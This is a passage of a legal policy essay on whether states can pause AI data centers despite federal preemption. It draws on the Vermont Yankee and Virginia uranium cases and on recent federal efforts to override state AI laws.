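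Federal law can override a state law even when the state gives an economic reason for it. The Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (2011) explains that it does so when the state law has a "direct and substantial" effect on the safety of building and running a nuclear plant. Some judges also look behind a state's stated reasons. Vermont passed two laws that let its legislature close the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant by failing to act. According to the Second Circuit's *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, the trial judge found Vermont's stated purposes unpersuasive, read the committee hearings and floor debates, and found "overwhelming evidence" that legislators were worried about radiation. In 2013 the Second Circuit agreed that federal law overrode both acts. California had been more careful and had set out its economic case in a committee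 report.

### Virginia's uranium ban

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to motive in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). The company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, about 119 million pounds of ore. Virginia had adopted a one-year moratorium on uranium mining in 1982, then extended it until the legislature created a permit system. The legislature never created one, so the moratorium was still in force 37 years later.

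Federal regulators control the milling of uranium and the storage of the radioactive waste, but not mining on private land. The company said that Virginia had banned mining because it distrusted the federal safety rules for the later steps. Virginia accepted this for the sake of argument at that stage of the case, and still won by six votes to three. The six justices in the majority split evenly over the reason, as the opinions published by the U.S. Supreme Court show:

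- **Neil Gorsuch**, writing for three justices, thought judges should normally ask what a state did, not why. Otherwise they would have to question legislators under oath, and might strike down a law in one state while upholding an identical law in another. He warned that such inquiries would encourage "secrecy and subterfuge".
- **Ruth Bader Ginsburg**, writing for three others, thought Virginia could ban mining for any reason because Congress had left mining to the states. She declined to join Gorsuch's broader warning and accepted that judges may sometimes need to ask about purpose.
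- **John Roberts**, writing for the three dissenters, thought the ruling would let a state evade federal law if it was not "boneheaded enough to express its real purpose in the statute". He cited a case in which a state had tried to stop a nuclear facility by restricting its police, fire and garbage services.

Gorsuch and Roberts both worried about dishonesty. Gorsuch expected legislators to hide their motives if judges examined them, while Roberts expected that if judges ignored motive, states would do indirectly what they couldn't do openly. The ruling left the proper role of motive unclear, according to Hammond's *Opinion Analysis* (2019).

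### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

In the nuclear cases, motive mattered because Congress had reserved nuclear safety for federal regulators. It has not done this for AI. "There is no federal law that categorically preempts the states in this arena," a law professor named Parenteau says in E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI*. A state can therefore say openly that it is pausing data centers because it fears AI. Ginsburg's reasoning might protect that state even if Congress began to regulate model training, because a company has to build a data center before it trains a model there, much as uranium mining has to come before milling.

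AI-risk advocates could weaken this protection by getting the federal law they want. If Congress created an AI regulator like the NRC and gave it sole authority over AI safety, states might no longer be able to halt data centers out of fear of AI, but could still halt them over water or electricity costs. Ruth's argument would then be safer in court than Helen's, and Tom would have more reason to lie. Congress could avoid this by including a clause that preserves state power over siting, whatever a state's motive.

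A state that openly tried to slow AI across the country might also face a claim that it was regulating other states' commerce. Such claims became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs affected. Congress has the least need for a pretext, since it can regulate a national industry for almost any reason.

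### Do federal moves against state AI laws spare data centers?

Since late 2025, the White House has said that its plans to override state AI laws would leave data-center siting to the states. An earlier proposal in Congress might have limited state control over siting. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that restrict AI models or systems. The text did not mention data centers, but it defined an AI system to include hardware and utilities that operate using AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned that the ban would undercut state power over the permitting, construction and operation of data centers.

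The House ban exempted rules that treated AI like other technology or made it easier to build. A general noise limit would probably have survived, but a moratorium on AI data centers might not have. The Senate removed the ban before the bill became law. *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, from the Democratic-aligned Center for American Progress Action, points out that many Republicans who voted for the ban campaigned on local control in 2026. Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor of Wisconsin, promised to give communities "the final say".

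In December 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to draft a national AI law that would override conflicting state laws. The draft must not override state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The exception for permitting reforms could be important because a federal deadline for approving all large construction projects would be generally applicable and might make a one-year moratorium unlawful.

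Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* explains that the promise to spare state data-center laws appears in the order's instructions for model legislation. The order also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding, and the promise does not clearly limit either action. The Center for American Progress argues that the order does not keep the administration's promise on data-center laws. But the president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force would still have to persuade a judge that an existing federal law or the Constitution forbids a moratorium.

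The House draft of June 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as overriding state laws "related to AI development". If Congress adopted wording that broad without an exemption for siting, a moratorium's stated purpose could decide whether it survived. Lawyers for a state that had paused all large industrial buildings over water and noise could argue that the pause had nothing to do with AI development, but they would struggle to say so if the moratorium stated that its purpose was to slow AI.
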